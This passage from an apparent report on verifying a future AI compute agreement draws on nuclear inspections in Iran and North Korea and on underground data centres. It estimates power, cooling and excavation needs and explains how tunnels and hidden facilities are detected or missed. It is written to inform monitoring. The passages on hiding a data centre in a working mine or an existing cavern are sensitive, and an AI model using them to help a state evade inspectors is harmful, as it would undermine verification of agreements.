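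The IAEA also knows less about the uranium than it once did. When the attacks began, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, and it had verified all but 8 kilograms. That is enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. As solid uranium hexafluoride it would fill only about 130 litres, less than a bathtub, though the cylinders take up more room. The IAEA normally aims to check such material every month, but by June 2026 it could no longer give the stock's size, composition or location. Grossi said in March that a significant amount was probably still in the Isfahan tunnels, but this is an inference from the last inspections and satellite images.

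The gap in inspectors' knowledge is older for centrifuges, because in February 2021 Iran ended the IAEA's access to the workshops that make and assemble them. Iran therefore had more than four years before the bombing to build machines that inspectors never counted. If inspectors returned, they could weigh whatever uranium Iran showed them, but they would have no reliable total to compare the centrifuges with. An AI agreement would have the same problem if inspectors lost track of a state's chips for a few years. They might later find every declared data centre in order but miss the chips that the state had moved elsewhere.

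By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every Iranian nuclear facility that the 2025 attacks had spared, except a power station in the early stages of construction. In June they inspected the reactor at Bushehr. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) reported that month that visits to the enrichment plants were a key part of an interim deal between Iran and the United States. The visits had not happened by 19 November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran says attacks and continuing threats have made normal inspections impracticable.

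### The mountains near Natanz

Two more tunnel complexes lie in the mountains south of Natanz. Iran built the first in 2007, left it dormant for more than a decade and then slowly brought it back into use. In August 2025 workers were covering its entrances with thick concrete slabs and burying them. Albright and colleagues wonder whether Iran moved uranium or equipment there before the American strikes, partly because an image from 18 June shows a lorry leaving the area. The image is weak evidence, because it cannot show what the lorry was carrying and there are many reasons to drive a lorry to a construction site.

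The second complex, which Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain, is under construction up to 100 metres below the surface. Albright's institute has followed it since digging began in late 2020. Satellite images show four entrances, a shifting pile of spoil, and water running steadily out of one tunnel, which may have delayed that entrance. By September 2025 a wall surrounded the entire mountain, and a fence was going up behind it. The institute concluded that the site was near completion but not yet operating. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction in 2026 than at any earlier time. Nobody outside Iran has shown what the tunnels are for. They could hold an enrichment plant, a centrifuge factory, or both.

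The official claims about these sites go further than the evidence on several points.

| Question | Official claims | What inspectors and images show |
|---|---|---|
| Is Iran still enriching uranium? | Iran said in November 2025 that it had stopped because of the attacks | The IAEA has no access and cannot confirm this |
| Is Pickaxe Mountain active? | Iran says there is no nuclear activity; Trump said in November 2026 that there had been no recent "real activity" | Heavy construction in 2026; no inspector has been inside |
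| What happened to the fourth enrichment plant? | Iran says it came under attack | Its exact location and contents are unknown |

Trump's remark does not necessarily contradict Bermudez, because work may have slowed since September, or Trump may have meant only nuclear work. Trump also said that the United States would "definitely" hit the mountain if it attacked again. Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026) cites a CNN report that the United States is developing new ways to strike the site, because it is thought to be able to withstand current US bombs.

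The newest site is even harder to interpret. Cook reports that Iran is digging at Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Visible work started in December 2025, and a picture from 24 November 2026 shows at least four tunnel entrances, checkpoints and a perimeter wall. Albright's institute would not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, thought the entrances looked more like those of a missile base, but that it was too early to tell. If Lair is right, Behjatabad is not part of the nuclear programme, but analysts could not have known this from the first year of pictures.

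Iran's record suggests that a large underground site is hard to keep secret. Outsiders located Natanz before it operated and Fordow more than two years before it began enriching, and they have followed Pickaxe Mountain from the start. However, the record leaves out any site that nobody found, and Iran's fourth enrichment plant has been hard to locate even though Iran declared it. Building underground hid what was inside the sites better than it hid the sites themselves. This mattered little at Fordow while inspectors had access, but since June 2025 satellites have been able to show only activity at the entrances.

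### A few hundred kilowatts

Centrifuges need so little power that almost nothing about a plant's energy supply has to be unusual. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 of them. A modern centrifuge uses roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per unit. Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, the average power is:

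5,000 × 50 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 29 kW

Iran's older centrifuges are less efficient, and a plant also needs pumps, lighting and ventilation. Allowing ten times as much power for all this gives about 290 kW, enough for only about 190 H100s at 1.5 kW each.

| | Centrifuge plant making one bomb's worth a year | Data centre with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 0.3 MW | 150 MW |
| Cooling water, warming by 10 degrees | 7 litres a second | 3,600 litres a second |
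| Or air inlets, at 5 metres a second | About 5 square metres | About 2,500 square metres |

The centrifuges would not need a river, a cooling tower or a special power line. Their heat could leave through a few ordinary ventilation grilles, and their electricity use would not stand out within that of any factory or army base. If Iran started from its 60% enriched uranium, most of the separative work would already be done, so a much smaller plant would be enough. Even one small site in a dispersed AI project, with 5,000 H100s, would use about 25 times as much power as the centrifuge plant in the table.

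AI chips are easier to hide than centrifuges in some other ways. Companies sell them openly for ordinary purposes, whereas a buyer of centrifuge parts attracts attention from export authorities. A data centre needs no uranium and leaves no particles for inspectors to find. These advantages help a state acquire chips and deny having used them, but they don't hide the heat the chips give off while running. Fordow's builders needed rock mainly to protect the centrifuges, because an ordinary factory can hide an electrical load of a few hundred kilowatts. North Korea, for example, has enriched uranium in plain industrial buildings.

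## North Korea's plain industrial buildings and an empty tunnel

The first of these buildings to become public was at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex and one of the most closely watched places in the world. On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials showed the building's centrifuges to three visitors from Stanford University, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1998, American intelligence had made the opposite mistake, suspecting that tunnels at Kumchang-ri, not far from Yongbyon, were for a secret nuclear plant. Inspectors found the tunnels empty.

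### A building Hecker had already visited

Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, describes entering what looked like a new building and climbing to an observation window on the second floor. He had expected a few small cascades at most, but he saw two long halls with more than a thousand centrifuges in neat rows. The chief engineer said the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, with a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year. That could produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year if North Korea rearranged the cascades. The engineer also said that the plant was already running, which Hecker could not check. The guides hurried the visitors along and admitted that they had not wanted to show them the plant but had been ordered to.

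Hecker later realised that he had been in the same building in February 2008, when it was a workshop for reactor fuel rods and he had gone to confirm that North Korea had disabled it. According to the guides, the conversion began in April 2009 and ended a few days before he returned, so it took about 19 months. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022) records that inspectors last had access to the fuel plant on 15 April 2009 and left the country the next day. If the guides' date is right, work on the hall began within about two weeks after the inspectors left, or shortly before.

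Foreign analysts had reason to look for an enrichment plant, because North Korea announced in June 2009 that it would start enriching uranium and said in September that its experiments had succeeded. Analysts were also studying pictures of Yongbyon, and had already spotted the construction site of a new reactor that Hecker saw on the same trip. The reactor needed a pit about 40 by 50 metres and 7 metres deep, whereas crews could build the centrifuge hall under a roof, inside the old workshop. They renovated the outside of the workshop too, but such work is not suspicious at a busy fuel plant.

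Hecker wrote that the hall had gone undetected and that an equally large one elsewhere would be difficult to find. He could speak only about public information, and American agencies may have known more. The 2,000 centrifuges were far more than he and most other analysts had estimated.

Like Iran's plants, the hall needed little electricity. The same calculation gives an average of about 46 kW, or about 0.5 MW with the tenfold allowance for other equipment. Hecker's hosts said each hall was 50 metres long, and he guessed they were 12 to 15 metres wide, so their total area would be at most 1,500 square metres. The same floor would hold about 7,500 H100-equivalents by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, and these would use about 7.5 MW. A state could install them as discreetly as North Korea installed its centrifuges, but they would need about 15 times as much cooling.

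Even the centrifuges needed some cooling equipment outdoors. From early 2012 the IAEA saw cooling units working beside the hall and took this as a sign that the plant was running. North Korea removed the units in late August 2021. Other signs suggested that enrichment continued, possibly with a different cooling system, so an analyst relying only on the cooling units would have wrongly concluded that the plant had closed.

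### The argument over Kangson

At Kangson, on the outskirts of Pyongyang, analysts found the building but disagreed for years about its purpose. *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site*, published in The Diplomat in July 2018, publicly identified the site. Jeffrey Lewis, who later helped to find China's silos, led the team that located it. According to Gudbergsdottir, writing for the Middlebury Institute in California, where the team was based, the search began after reports of a site "believed to be called Kangsong", so the team had a name before it found the building. North Korea had started work there in 2001 and finished the outside of the main hall by January 2003, more than 15 years before the site became public.

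The sceptics published their objections on 38 North, a website about North Korea. *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) argued that scores of North Korean factories have fences, workers' housing and monuments to the ruling family. Olli Heinonen, who had once run the IAEA's inspections, raised the most detailed objections in *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020).

| Evidence | For enrichment | Against enrichment |
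|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Large trucks came regularly, and the hall had an opening big enough for them | Governments watching the site had reported no deliveries of uranium cylinders, though a full plant would need 40 to 60 a year |
| Snow on the roof | It melted, so the building was warm | It also melted in January 2003, while builders were still working on the interior |
| Cooling equipment | None visible | Yongbyon and Pakistan's Kahuta plant, which use the same type of centrifuge, have visible air-conditioning units |
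| Main hall | It had room for 5,000 to 6,000 centrifuges | It was taller than centrifuges need, and its windows suggested a heavy upper floor |
| Security | A wall about a kilometre long surrounded the site | Yongbyon has several layers of security, while Kangson looked more like an ordinary arms factory |

The snow was poor evidence for either side, because any heated workshop would melt it. The missing cylinders were also inconclusive, because forty to sixty deliveries a year is only about one a week, and a commercial satellite could easily miss them all, though Heinonen thought governments with better coverage should have noticed some. The missing cooling equipment was a stronger objection, since centrifuges need a steady temperature.

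Heinonen concluded that Kangson probably made centrifuge parts, and that only an inspection could establish what the site was used for. Business Recorder's *Mysterious N.Korea site may be building nuclear components, report says* quoted a Korea specialist who said that European intelligence officials were more cautious than American ones about calling Kangson an enrichment plant. By 2022 the IAEA leaned towards the view that it was one, but the agency's published reasons were circumstantial. Kangson's construction date fitted the agency's idea of how the programme had developed, and the site shared some features with the hall at Yongbyon.

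North Korea itself then supplied much better evidence. In September 2024 its state media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, among centrifuges at an unnamed plant. According to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), builders had added an annex to Kangson's main hall between February and April that year. Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site* describes how Lewis compared the new photographs with satellite images from Kangson's construction, matching the support columns, the offices around the edge and the halls in the middle. The comparison worked only because someone had kept pictures of the building without its roof. American analysts had used the same method at Al Kibar.

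Experts were at first divided over whether the photographs showed Kangson, Yongbyon or a third site, according to Daily NK's *Kangson conundrum*. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) said they showed at least two rooms, one possibly at Yongbyon and the other in an unknown place. That November, Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the photographs were consistent with the main building and annex at Kangson, which he called an "undeclared enrichment facility". In August 2026 the IAEA reported signs that enrichment in the annex had begun in January, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

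Kangson is therefore very probably an enrichment plant, although no inspector has been inside. It may also make centrifuge parts. Nobody has shown publicly when enrichment began there, so we cannot say exactly how long North Korea kept it secret. American intelligence had its own name for the site before 2018, so the secret was less complete than the public record suggests.

### A second plant at Yongbyon

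Analysts were much quicker to recognise the next plant. Work on a new building at Yongbyon began in December 2024, and the exterior was complete by May 2025. The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns* reports that by August 2025 the IAEA had pointed out the building's resemblance to Kangson. On 3 June 2026, state media published photographs of Kim at a new enrichment plant without giving its location. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) notes that the IAEA had been tracking the Yongbyon building since its construction. By late August the agency had compared the photographs with its construction images and identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant.

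North Korea had reused a design, so one confirmed example made the others easier to recognise, as with China's silo covers. Arms Control Wonk's *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* points out that the earlier halls at Yongbyon and the original ones at Kahuta all have an inner hall 93 metres long, and that Kangson has a similar layout.

The new plant also weakened one of Heinonen's arguments against Kangson being an enrichment plant. He had argued that centrifuges would not go on an upper floor, because each stands on a concrete pad weighing several hundred kilograms. The 2026 photographs indicate that the new building has cascades on both floors, with room for up to 28 in total. Yongbyon's first hall had also apparently kept running without its usual cooling units. Heinonen's reasoning was sensible at the time, but it relied on how enrichment plants usually look. Analysts could make the same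 mistake with a data centre if they ruled out every building without fans on its roof.

The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that North Korea started another extension to the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September 2026 and finished the exterior by late October. At that speed, analysts have only about six weeks to photograph a building's interior before the roof covers it. The same report lists Kusong as a third suspected enrichment site.

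### Melting ice at Yongbyon

Centrifuge plants are a harder test for satellites than data centres would be. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) contrasts them with North Korea's plutonium reactors, which are easy to find and monitor from commercial images. Much of the difference comes from the amount of energy involved. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites an estimate by VERTIC, a British research group, that Kangson and the two Yongbyon plants can together perform 90,900 separative work units a year. At 50 kilowatt-hours each, their average power is:

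90,900 × 50 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 519 kW

Even with the tenfold allowance, all of North Korea's known enrichment would use about 5 MW, or a thirtieth of the power of one 150 MW data centre.

The small power reactor at Yongbyon whose pit Hecker saw in 2010 is a closer match. It can produce 100 MW of heat and draws its cooling water from the river beside it. From mid-October 2023 the IAEA saw water pouring almost continuously from the cooling system. This did not prove that the reactor was running, because operators can test pumps with cold water. During a cold spell in mid-December, images showed steam above the outflow and melted ice in the river. The IAEA took this to mean that the water was warm and the reactor had started.

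A 150 MW data centre in the same place would release more heat than this reactor at full power. The reactor was still being tested that winter and may have been running well below full power, so even a smaller data centre might have melted the ice. Melted ice would not be visible as a sign in summer, or on a river as large as the Yenisei.

Thermal infrared imagery could help in warmer weather. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes how students and professional analysts combined thermal and ordinary images and concluded that a North Korean reactor thought to be dormant was probably running. But they already knew the building was a reactor, and they could not have learned that from its heat alone.

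### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors. A few years later, American intelligence noticed a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, which the Arms Control Association places about 40 kilometres north-west of Yongbyon. American officials feared that North Korea was building an underground reactor there, which would have broken the deal. The suspicion was reasonable, because North Korea had made plutonium before, was not allowed to make it at its known sites, and had not explained the excavation.

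Getting inspectors into the site took months of negotiation. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, North Korean officials said in December 1998 that the site was for storing food, and asked for $300 million to let Americans see it. They also described it as a national security site. On 16 March 1999 North Korea agreed to a visit in May and further visits later. In return, the United States promised to take a step towards better political and economic relations.

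Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the State Department's report on the first visit. A team of 14, including technical experts, was at the site from 20 to 22 May. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the team found that the digging was almost complete, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock. The Americans concluded, partly from the tunnels' size and layout, that this was not a nuclear site. The U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) says that nothing had changed when a second team visited a year later, and describes "an extensive, empty tunnel complex".

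North Korea had five months after the December talks to remove anything incriminating. But a reactor needs a finished hall, heavy foundations and cooling pipes, and crews could not easily have stripped all of these out and left bare rock. The same delay would help the operator of a hidden data centre more, because computing equipment is much easier to remove.

The visits could not show what North Korea would do with the tunnels later. Critics said it could still turn them into a nuclear plant, and the American negotiators had insisted on the right to return partly for this reason. An empty cavern would be a greater worry under an AI agreement, because installing computers in it would take much less time than building a reactor.

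### The price of a false alarm

After the first inspection, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food through the World Food Programme and other organisations. The food was worth about $300 million, the amount North Korea had first demanded in cash. Some of it might have arrived anyway, because the United States was already sending food for famine relief. The inspection had value even though it found nothing. The Clinton administration called it essential to preserving the Agreed Framework, according to the Arms Control Association, and that agreement was keeping North Korea's known plutonium reactor shut. But paying for access sets a bad precedent, since a state could earn more food or money by digging another suspicious tunnel.

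False alarms also reduce trust. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, quotes North Korea's state news agency calling the site "nothing but an empty tunnel" and using the result against hardliners in the US Congress. A government that raised several false alarms would find it harder to win support for the next inspection, even if its evidence was better.

The Americans were right that North Korea wanted another route to a bomb, but they were looking in the wrong place. Hecker thinks that its enrichment programme sped up in the 1990s through dealings with the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. North Korea began building the plain hall at Kangson, near the capital, in 2001, the year after a second team of American inspectors visited the tunnels at Kumchang-ri. The public did not learn about the hall for 17 years. Satellite images gave analysts good reason to ask about both sites but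 could not show what either was for. Inspectors answered that question at Kumchang-ri in three days, while the best evidence about Kangson came from North Korea's own photographs.

An AI agreement would probably produce many more false alarms, because ordinary buildings that look like data centres are far more common than tunnels that look like reactors. If every visit cost as much as the first one to Kumchang-ri, checking 100 buildings would cost $30 billion. States could avoid most of this expense by agreeing to routine visits at short notice before any particular building was under suspicion. A false alarm would then take up a few days of inspectors' time, and asking to see a building would not amount to an accusation. Without such visits, governments would have to save their demands for the most suspicious sites and might never ask to see a plain industrial building.

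## Data centres in mines, bunkers and tunnels

An empty cavern like the one at Kumchang-ri would give the builder of a data centre a head start. Companies now run data centres in old mines, wartime bunkers and purpose-built tunnels. These sites show how much computing fits underground and what still has to reach the surface, but not whether a data centre can be kept secret, because the companies advertise them.

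### Existing underground sites

Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former mine beside a fjord on Norway's west coast. It opened in 2017 and could grow to 200 MW, according to DatacenterDynamics, with 120,000 square metres of floor in 75 halls. Some of the halls are still empty. A loop of fresh water collects the heat and passes it to fjord water, which Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* puts at 8°C. One level has 12 heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each, BeBeez reports. Removing their combined 90 MW would take about 2.2 cubic metres of fjord water a second if the water warmed by 10°C, and a single large pipe could deliver that.

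Lefdal recently raised its power supply from 20 to 80 MW by connecting to the regional 132-kilovolt grid. It put the new transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain, and Datacenter Forum quotes the company as saying that this keeps out intruders and drones. Analysts judged the capacity of the substation at Colossus from its size, but they could not do the same at Lefdal because the transformers are hidden from view. They could still see the incoming line, but a line's voltage gives only a rough idea of how much power it carries.

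Pionen, about 30 metres below Stockholm, is far smaller. It began as a 1943 civil-defence bunker (Miller, 2026, *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*). The internet provider Bahnhof now runs it and uses diesel engines from German submarines for backup power. When the data centre opened in 2008, it was described as having about 1.5 MW of cooling. In Boyers, Pennsylvania, the storage company Iron Mountain stores documents and film and runs a data centre in a limestone mine that closed in the early 1950s. The mine has one entrance road and stays at about 12 to 13°C all year. Iron Mountain cools the computers with water from a lake inside the mine.

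The rock around a mine is cool, but it conducts heat too slowly to cool a large data centre. Suppose a 150 MW data centre kept 40,000 square metres of cavern wall, floor and roof 20 degrees warmer than the surrounding rock. The rock would absorb an average of only about 0.4 MW over the first year, and less each year after that. A lake is better, but the same data centre would warm a million cubic metres of still water by 10 degrees in just over three days. A site this large therefore needs a flow of water or air from outside. Boyers can rely on its lake because its load is modest.

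Tencent, the Chinese internet company, cut its own tunnels into a hill in Guizhou, in south-western China, and began trial operation there in 2018. It planned for 300,000 servers and more than 30,000 square metres of tunnel. At the 300 to 500 watts typical of an ordinary server, the full site would use 90 to 150 MW. Tencent chose the province partly for its cool air and cheap electricity.

| Site | Power | Share of Colossus 2 |
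|---|---|---|
| Pionen | About 1.5 MW (cooling) | 0.2% |
| Lefdal, current supply | 80 MW | 8% |
| Tencent in Guizhou, if full | 90–150 MW (estimated from server numbers) | 10–16% |
| Lefdal, planned maximum | 200 MW | 21% |
| Colossus 2, above ground | 946 MW (computing equipment only) | 100% |

No known underground site comes close to the largest AI clusters, but an agreement might set its limit far below their size, and newer chips need much less power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* estimates that a surface site in southern Norway runs 51,000 H100-equivalents on 42 MW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects that a site under construction in the north will run 265,000 on 92 MW by the end of 2026. If Lefdal gave its whole 80 MW to computers, it could run about 97,000 H100-equivalents at the first ratio and 230,000 at the second. Cooling would take some of that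 power, but at the second ratio an existing mine could still hold the 100,000 H100-equivalent project used as an example throughout this subject.

### A lawful reason to dig

Attacks on data centres in 2026 gave governments a plausible reason to move them into mountains, which would have been harder to explain before. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that by September Amazon had given up on restoring data held only at two of these sites. In October, after Russian strikes on data centres in Kyiv, Ukraine hit three of the six data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest search company, within a week. One of them, at Kaluga, was Russia's largest data centre at 63 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's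 *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

Russia's digital ministry has issued recommendations that sort critical data centres into three categories. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) reports that the top category covers sites whose loss would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. The ministry recommends building new ones underground or in bunkers, and protecting their cooling and power equipment as well as the server halls. It also recommends that owners of existing centres make them less visible from the air. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) adds that the recommendations apply regardless of who owns or operates the site.

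Several Russian projects are under discussion. Rostelecom, the country's largest internet provider, is in talks with the mining company Nornickel about a joint underground data centre, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). Век's *Глава Кузбасса предложил прятать дата-центры в угольные карьеры* (2026) reports that Ilya Seredyuk, the governor of the Kuzbass coal region, has proposed lowering a 16-storey block into a worked-out open pit up to 300 metres deep, roofing it over and laying out a park on top. Satellites would almost certainly detect the construction, but an observer who first looked after the trees had grown would need archived images to know what was there.

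Six people told Reuters that the United Arab Emirates was revising its plan for a 5 GW AI campus near Abu Dhabi because of the Iran war (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that the first phase, which includes a 1 GW cluster, would go ahead with better protection, while the rest would probably be split among several places. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones, such as military data centres, inside mountains.

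Cost estimates vary widely. Lefdal's owners told Capacity Media that using a former mine costs 40 to 50% as much as building above ground. *Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a Russian analyst, Eldar Murtazin, who expects a data centre in a former mine to cost two to five times as much as one on the surface. Lefdal's owners have an interest in the lower figure, but their mine also has large, dry halls next to a fjord. Murtazin was thinking of mines where the operator would have to pump out groundwater and would struggle to find staff. A state determined to keep a data centre secret might pay five times as much anyway, though it would first look for a mine like Lefdal's.

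Because innocent data centres are now built underground too, a tunnel with a heavy power line is weaker evidence of cheating. Declared sites may be even harder to judge. Suppose a state declares 80 MW of computers in a mine with 75 halls but runs more behind a sealed door. The declared computers would account for the road, guards, water pipe and power line, and satellites cannot see which halls are in use. Inspectors would need to meter all the power entering the mine and walk through every hall.

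The American–Soviet arms-control agreements of the 1970s banned deliberate concealment that interfered with satellite monitoring. The same rule in an AI agreement would conflict with Russia's advice to make data centres less visible, so negotiators would have to decide which protective measures to allow. Anti-drone netting over the fans, which Russian operators have begun to install, is probably harmless to monitoring, but moving the transformers underground would hinder analysts more.

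### Designs and military projects of 2026

The Renaissance System, a company founded in 2026, has described a buried data centre that would hold up to 1,000 MW of computing on 30 acres and run without grid electricity or municipal water. Salivio (2026), in *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*, notes that nobody has verified these design targets in the field. The company hopes to sign its first deals in Virginia in early 2027.

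The heat alone is reason for doubt. If the cooling air warms by 10 degrees and moves at 5 metres a second, 1,000 MW needs about 16,600 square metres of inlets and the same area of outlets. Together they would cover 27% of the 30 acres. Evaporative cooling would need smaller openings but would use about 35,000 cubic metres of water a day. Perhaps the design solves this problem, but a buried site with vents over a quarter of its surface would not be hidden.

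A smaller American project is intended for the armed forces. Traysar has built a truck-mounted drilling platform called Terminus for putting infrastructure underground, and plans to combine it with portable data centres made by another company, Armada. The companies promise computing that would be hidden, protected and able to work when surface infrastructure fails, according to ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026). So far they only plan to explore the idea. Armada's largest module is 10 MW and its second largest is 1.77 MW, so a 150 MW project would need 15 of the larger modules or 85 of the smaller ones. Even one 10 MW module would need about 170 square metres of air inlets, with air moving at 5 metres a second, unless it had water nearby for cooling. A network of these modules would in effect be a dispersed project covered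 with some soil.

### How much rock 150 MW displaces

A state without a suitable mine has to dig, and the amount depends on how tightly it can pack the computers. The following example is for a new cavern in hard rock, cooled by water from outside. It uses these assumptions:

- **Racks:** Each uses 100 kW and needs 3 square metres of floor, including its share of the aisles.
- **Power and cooling equipment:** Transformers, switchgear, pumps and heat exchangers need 60 square metres per megawatt.
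- **Height:** The halls average 6 metres high, which leaves room for pipes, cables and an arched roof.
- **Access:** Entrance tunnels, escape routes and pipe tunnels add 25% to the volume.
- **Lorries:** Each carries 27 tonnes, which is 10 cubic metres of solid rock. Broken rock takes up about 1.6 times as much space, so the load fills 16 cubic metres.

At 100 kW per rack, 150 MW needs 1,500 racks. The floor area is:

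1,500 × 3 + 150 × 60 = 13,500 square metres

The builders therefore have to remove:

13,500 × 6 × 1.25 ≈ 101,000 cubic metres of rock

That is about 10,100 truckloads, or 14 a day for two years. Heaped 5 metres deep, the broken rock would cover 3.2 hectares, about four and a half football pitches, and would be easy to see in satellite images. But digging 1.3 kilometres of two-lane road tunnel with a cross-section of 80 square metres produces as much rock, and states build road tunnels all the time.

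Denser racks reduce the cavern space needed, but only up to a point. BeBeez reports that Lefdal can already support racks of 300 kW and is designing for 400 kW. The last row below uses Lefdal's own planned ratio of floor area to power, which allows much more space than a secretive builder would need.

| Layout for 150 MW | Racks | Floor area (m²) | Solid rock removed (m³) | Truckloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
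| 10 kW racks | 15,000 | 54,000 | 405,000 | 40,500 |
| 100 kW racks | 1,500 | 13,500 | 101,000 | 10,100 |
| 300 kW racks | 500 | 10,500 | 79,000 | 7,900 |
| 400 kW racks | 375 | 10,100 | 76,000 | 7,600 |
| Lefdal's floor area per megawatt | – | 90,000 | 675,000 | 67,500 |

Going from 10 kW to 100 kW racks cuts the digging by three-quarters. Tripling the density from there saves only another 22%, because transformers and pumps then take up most of the floor, and the space they need depends on total power.

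More efficient chips reduce excavation more than denser racks do. At the power use per H100-equivalent projected for Narvik, 100,000 of them would use about 35 MW. In 100 kW racks, they would need a cavern of about 23,000 cubic metres, or 2,300 truckloads of rock, compared with about 1,800 truckloads in 300 kW racks. A small quarry could absorb either amount unnoticed. Burying the whole 5 GW Emirati project in 100 kW racks would produce about 340,000 truckloads, which may be one reason officials are considering burying only parts of it.

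### How tunnels are found

Most methods of finding a tunnel detect the digging, so they are of little use when a state moves computers into an existing underground space.

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails | In an existing mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoil | Images from before and during the work | Builders use the rock for roads or tip it into a quarry or the sea | Little or no new spoil, and old heaps to hide it in |
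| Portals | Sharp images, preferably before anyone covers the entrance | A shed can hide an entrance, and its shape rarely shows its purpose | The entrances are already there |
| Traffic | Frequent images over months | Lorries look alike, and deliveries can go in at night | Mining explains it, if the mine is still working |
| Ventilation shafts | Sharp visible-light and thermal images | Water cooling removes most of the need | The mine already has shafts, but probably too few |
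| Ground movement | Repeated radar images of stable ground | Deep caverns in hard rock hardly move the surface | Old workings may be sinking anyway |
| Seismic sensing | Sensors within a few kilometres, during digging | Stops working when the digging stops | No new blasting, or blasting that looks like mining |
| Gravity and electrical surveys | People or low-flying aircraft over the site | Small or deep cavities, uneven ground | They detect the known mine |

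A working mine gives the best cover because it already has lorries, noise, fresh spoil and a heavy electrical load. It is also a practical place for computers. The first data centre in an operating mine has opened in the Dolomites, in northern Italy, according to a ServerNews headline.

Air cooling would make this cover less plausible. A large mine usually moves several hundred cubic metres of air a second, perhaps a thousand, but cooling 150 MW takes 12,400. Mine shafts can carry air faster than the 5 metres a second assumed so far. At 15 metres a second, a shaft 6 metres wide carries about 420 cubic metres a second, so the data centre would need 29 such shafts for fresh air and another 29 for exhaust, and a mine would have no good reason for that many. Water cooling avoids the need for these shafts, and many mines already pump out water, but the operator would still have to explain a discharge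 of 3.6 cubic metres a second that was 10 degrees too warm.

Radar satellites measure ground movement by comparing the phase of the returning waves (the point each has reached in its cycle) on successive passes. The European Sentinel-1 satellites use a wavelength of 5.6 centimetres. If the ground moves 2.8 centimetres away from the satellite, the wave's round trip grows by a full wavelength and the phase shifts by one whole cycle. With dozens of images, analysts can measure movements of a few millimetres a year on buildings or bare rock. Forests, snow and ploughed fields change too much between passes for reliable measurement.

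How far the surface sinks depends on depth and on how much the ground closes in around the tunnel. Engineers working in soft ground use this rule, in which the width of the trough is roughly half the tunnel's depth:

greatest sinking ≈ ground lost per metre of tunnel ÷ (2.5 × width of the trough)

A tunnel 30 metres down in clay, with a cross-section of 80 square metres, loses 0.8 cubic metres per metre of length if the ground closes in by 1% of that section. The surface then sinks by about 21 millimetres, which radar should detect easily. For the same tunnel 200 metres down in hard rock, with a loss of 0.1%, the rule gives about 0.3 millimetres. The rule is only a rough guide in rock, but radar would almost certainly miss a movement that small. So this method works best under cities and plains, where few states would choose to build a secret cavern.

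Seismic sensors can detect blasting and drilling. However, the stations that monitor nuclear tests are far apart and usually can't detect a tunnel blast of a few hundred kilograms of explosive, which crews normally set off in stages. A ring of sensors within a few kilometres could locate each blast and track the tunnel's progress, but the host state would have to allow it. Once construction ends, only pumps, fans and transformers make noise, and the ground weakens their hum over a short distance.

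Gravity surveys look for the missing mass of the rock. For a compact cavern, the pull directly overhead is weaker by roughly:

6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × density of rock × volume ÷ depth²

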